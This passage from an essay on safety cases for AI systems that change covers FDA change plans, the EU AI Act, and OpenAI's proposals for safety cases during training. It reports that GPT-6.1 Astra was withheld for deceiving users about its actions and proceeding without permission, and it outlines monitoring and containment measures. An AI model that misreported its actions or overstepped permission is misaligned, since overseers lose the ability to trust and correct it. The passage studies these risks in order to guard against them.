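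The amount of work a change causes also depends on how much the case relies on the part that changes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of approaches. At one end, engineers give the AI components no credit and rely entirely on simpler components that guard them. At the other, they try to show that the AI components are trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to stay near the first end because they think it is currently infeasible to understand AI components well enough. If a booking case gave the routine no credit, there would be no trials to repeat after an ordinary rewrite, but group tickets would still require a new check.

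The 2026 model GPT-6.1 Astra shows why evidence about one version may not apply to its successor. According to a Wall Street Journal report described by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the model's release after finding in internal tests that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released less than a month earlier. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

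### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have a similar problem when a product keeps changing after they have approved it. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalized in December 2024, recommends three parts:

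1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and installing each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many tumours as the approved one, without more false alarms. The maker could then install versions that met these conditions without submitting a new application. A version that also diagnosed heart disease would need a new application, because its intended use would be different.

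The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Such a system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The rule will have no practical effect until the duties for high-risk systems apply. The EU postponed those duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

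Both rules resemble proving in advance that certain kinds of change are safe, but they use tests and documents instead of proofs. They have the same drawback, because an agent that may rewrite any part of itself for any purpose cannot describe its future changes precisely enough for such a plan. Designers could still use a plan for routine changes and require a new review for the rest.

AI developers have begun to consider safety cases for training as well as for finished products. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model learns from rewards, so its weights keep changing. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI models as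 for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines. They recommend that developers:

- avoid rewarding a model for exploiting faults in its training tasks
- track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress
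- let versions of the model from the current run attack its own containment, to find gaps
- keep records of the model's actions in storage that nobody can alter afterwards
- monitor the run live, with an alarm that automatically pauses it.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use. OpenAI reported in a post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The evidence it relies on changes as a model advances. During training, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls around it become more important.

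### Objections

Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience in assessing the probability that a program is imperfect. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. A proof supports such a value but does not determine it, because the specification may be wrong or the proof checker faulty. One critical failure would invalidate the claim, and the engineers would then have to replace the whole channel.

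In the booking example, the exact probability of imperfection hardly matters before the change. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would only double, to 1 in 50,000, because common causes account for so much of it. After the change, when the routine's failure rate is known only to be below 1 in 100, the same mistake would raise the total from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Engineers therefore most need a reliable estimate of this probability when a system changes too quickly for thorough testing. If they cannot justify one, they can delay the change until they have tested the routine more.

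*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that applying safety cases to advanced AI immediately raises more basic, unsolved scientific problems about what an agent is. A safety case begins with a boundary between the system and its environment. The boundary must be wide enough to include the risks engineers are responsible for, but not so wide that they have to answer for things they cannot control. This is difficult when, for example, an agent can start copies of itself on other computers, because its boundary moves. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by enforcing a boundary, as OpenAI does when it cuts a training system off from the internet. This becomes harder after release, when the agent needs access to other systems to be useful.

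Assurance cases are also open to abuse, because the people who write them usually want the system approved. Suppose engineers test three versions of the booking routine on 300 requests each and report only the version that never failed. If every version fails on 1 request in 100, each has about a 5% chance of passing all 300, but the chance that at least one of the three passes is about 14%, so the report would be accurate but misleading. To prevent this, engineers can register each test before running it and count every attempt, as Wu and colleagues' statistical gate does. Keeping the results in storage that nobody can alter, as OpenAI recommends for records of its agents' actions, would also make unfavourable results harder to hide.

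Such rules do not help if an organization is determined to get around them. In thezvi's post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argues for looking beyond specific rules and new laws to the culture of AI companies. In the other post, thezvi is more hopeful about OpenAI's guidelines, doubting that they would be enough but rating them far ahead of current practice if the company fully implements them.

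Independent reviewers can reduce the problem if they have access to the system and the power to reject the case. The FDA has that power over medical devices. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A reviewer of the booking agent's case could start by asking the agent for a group ticket on a train with one seat left.
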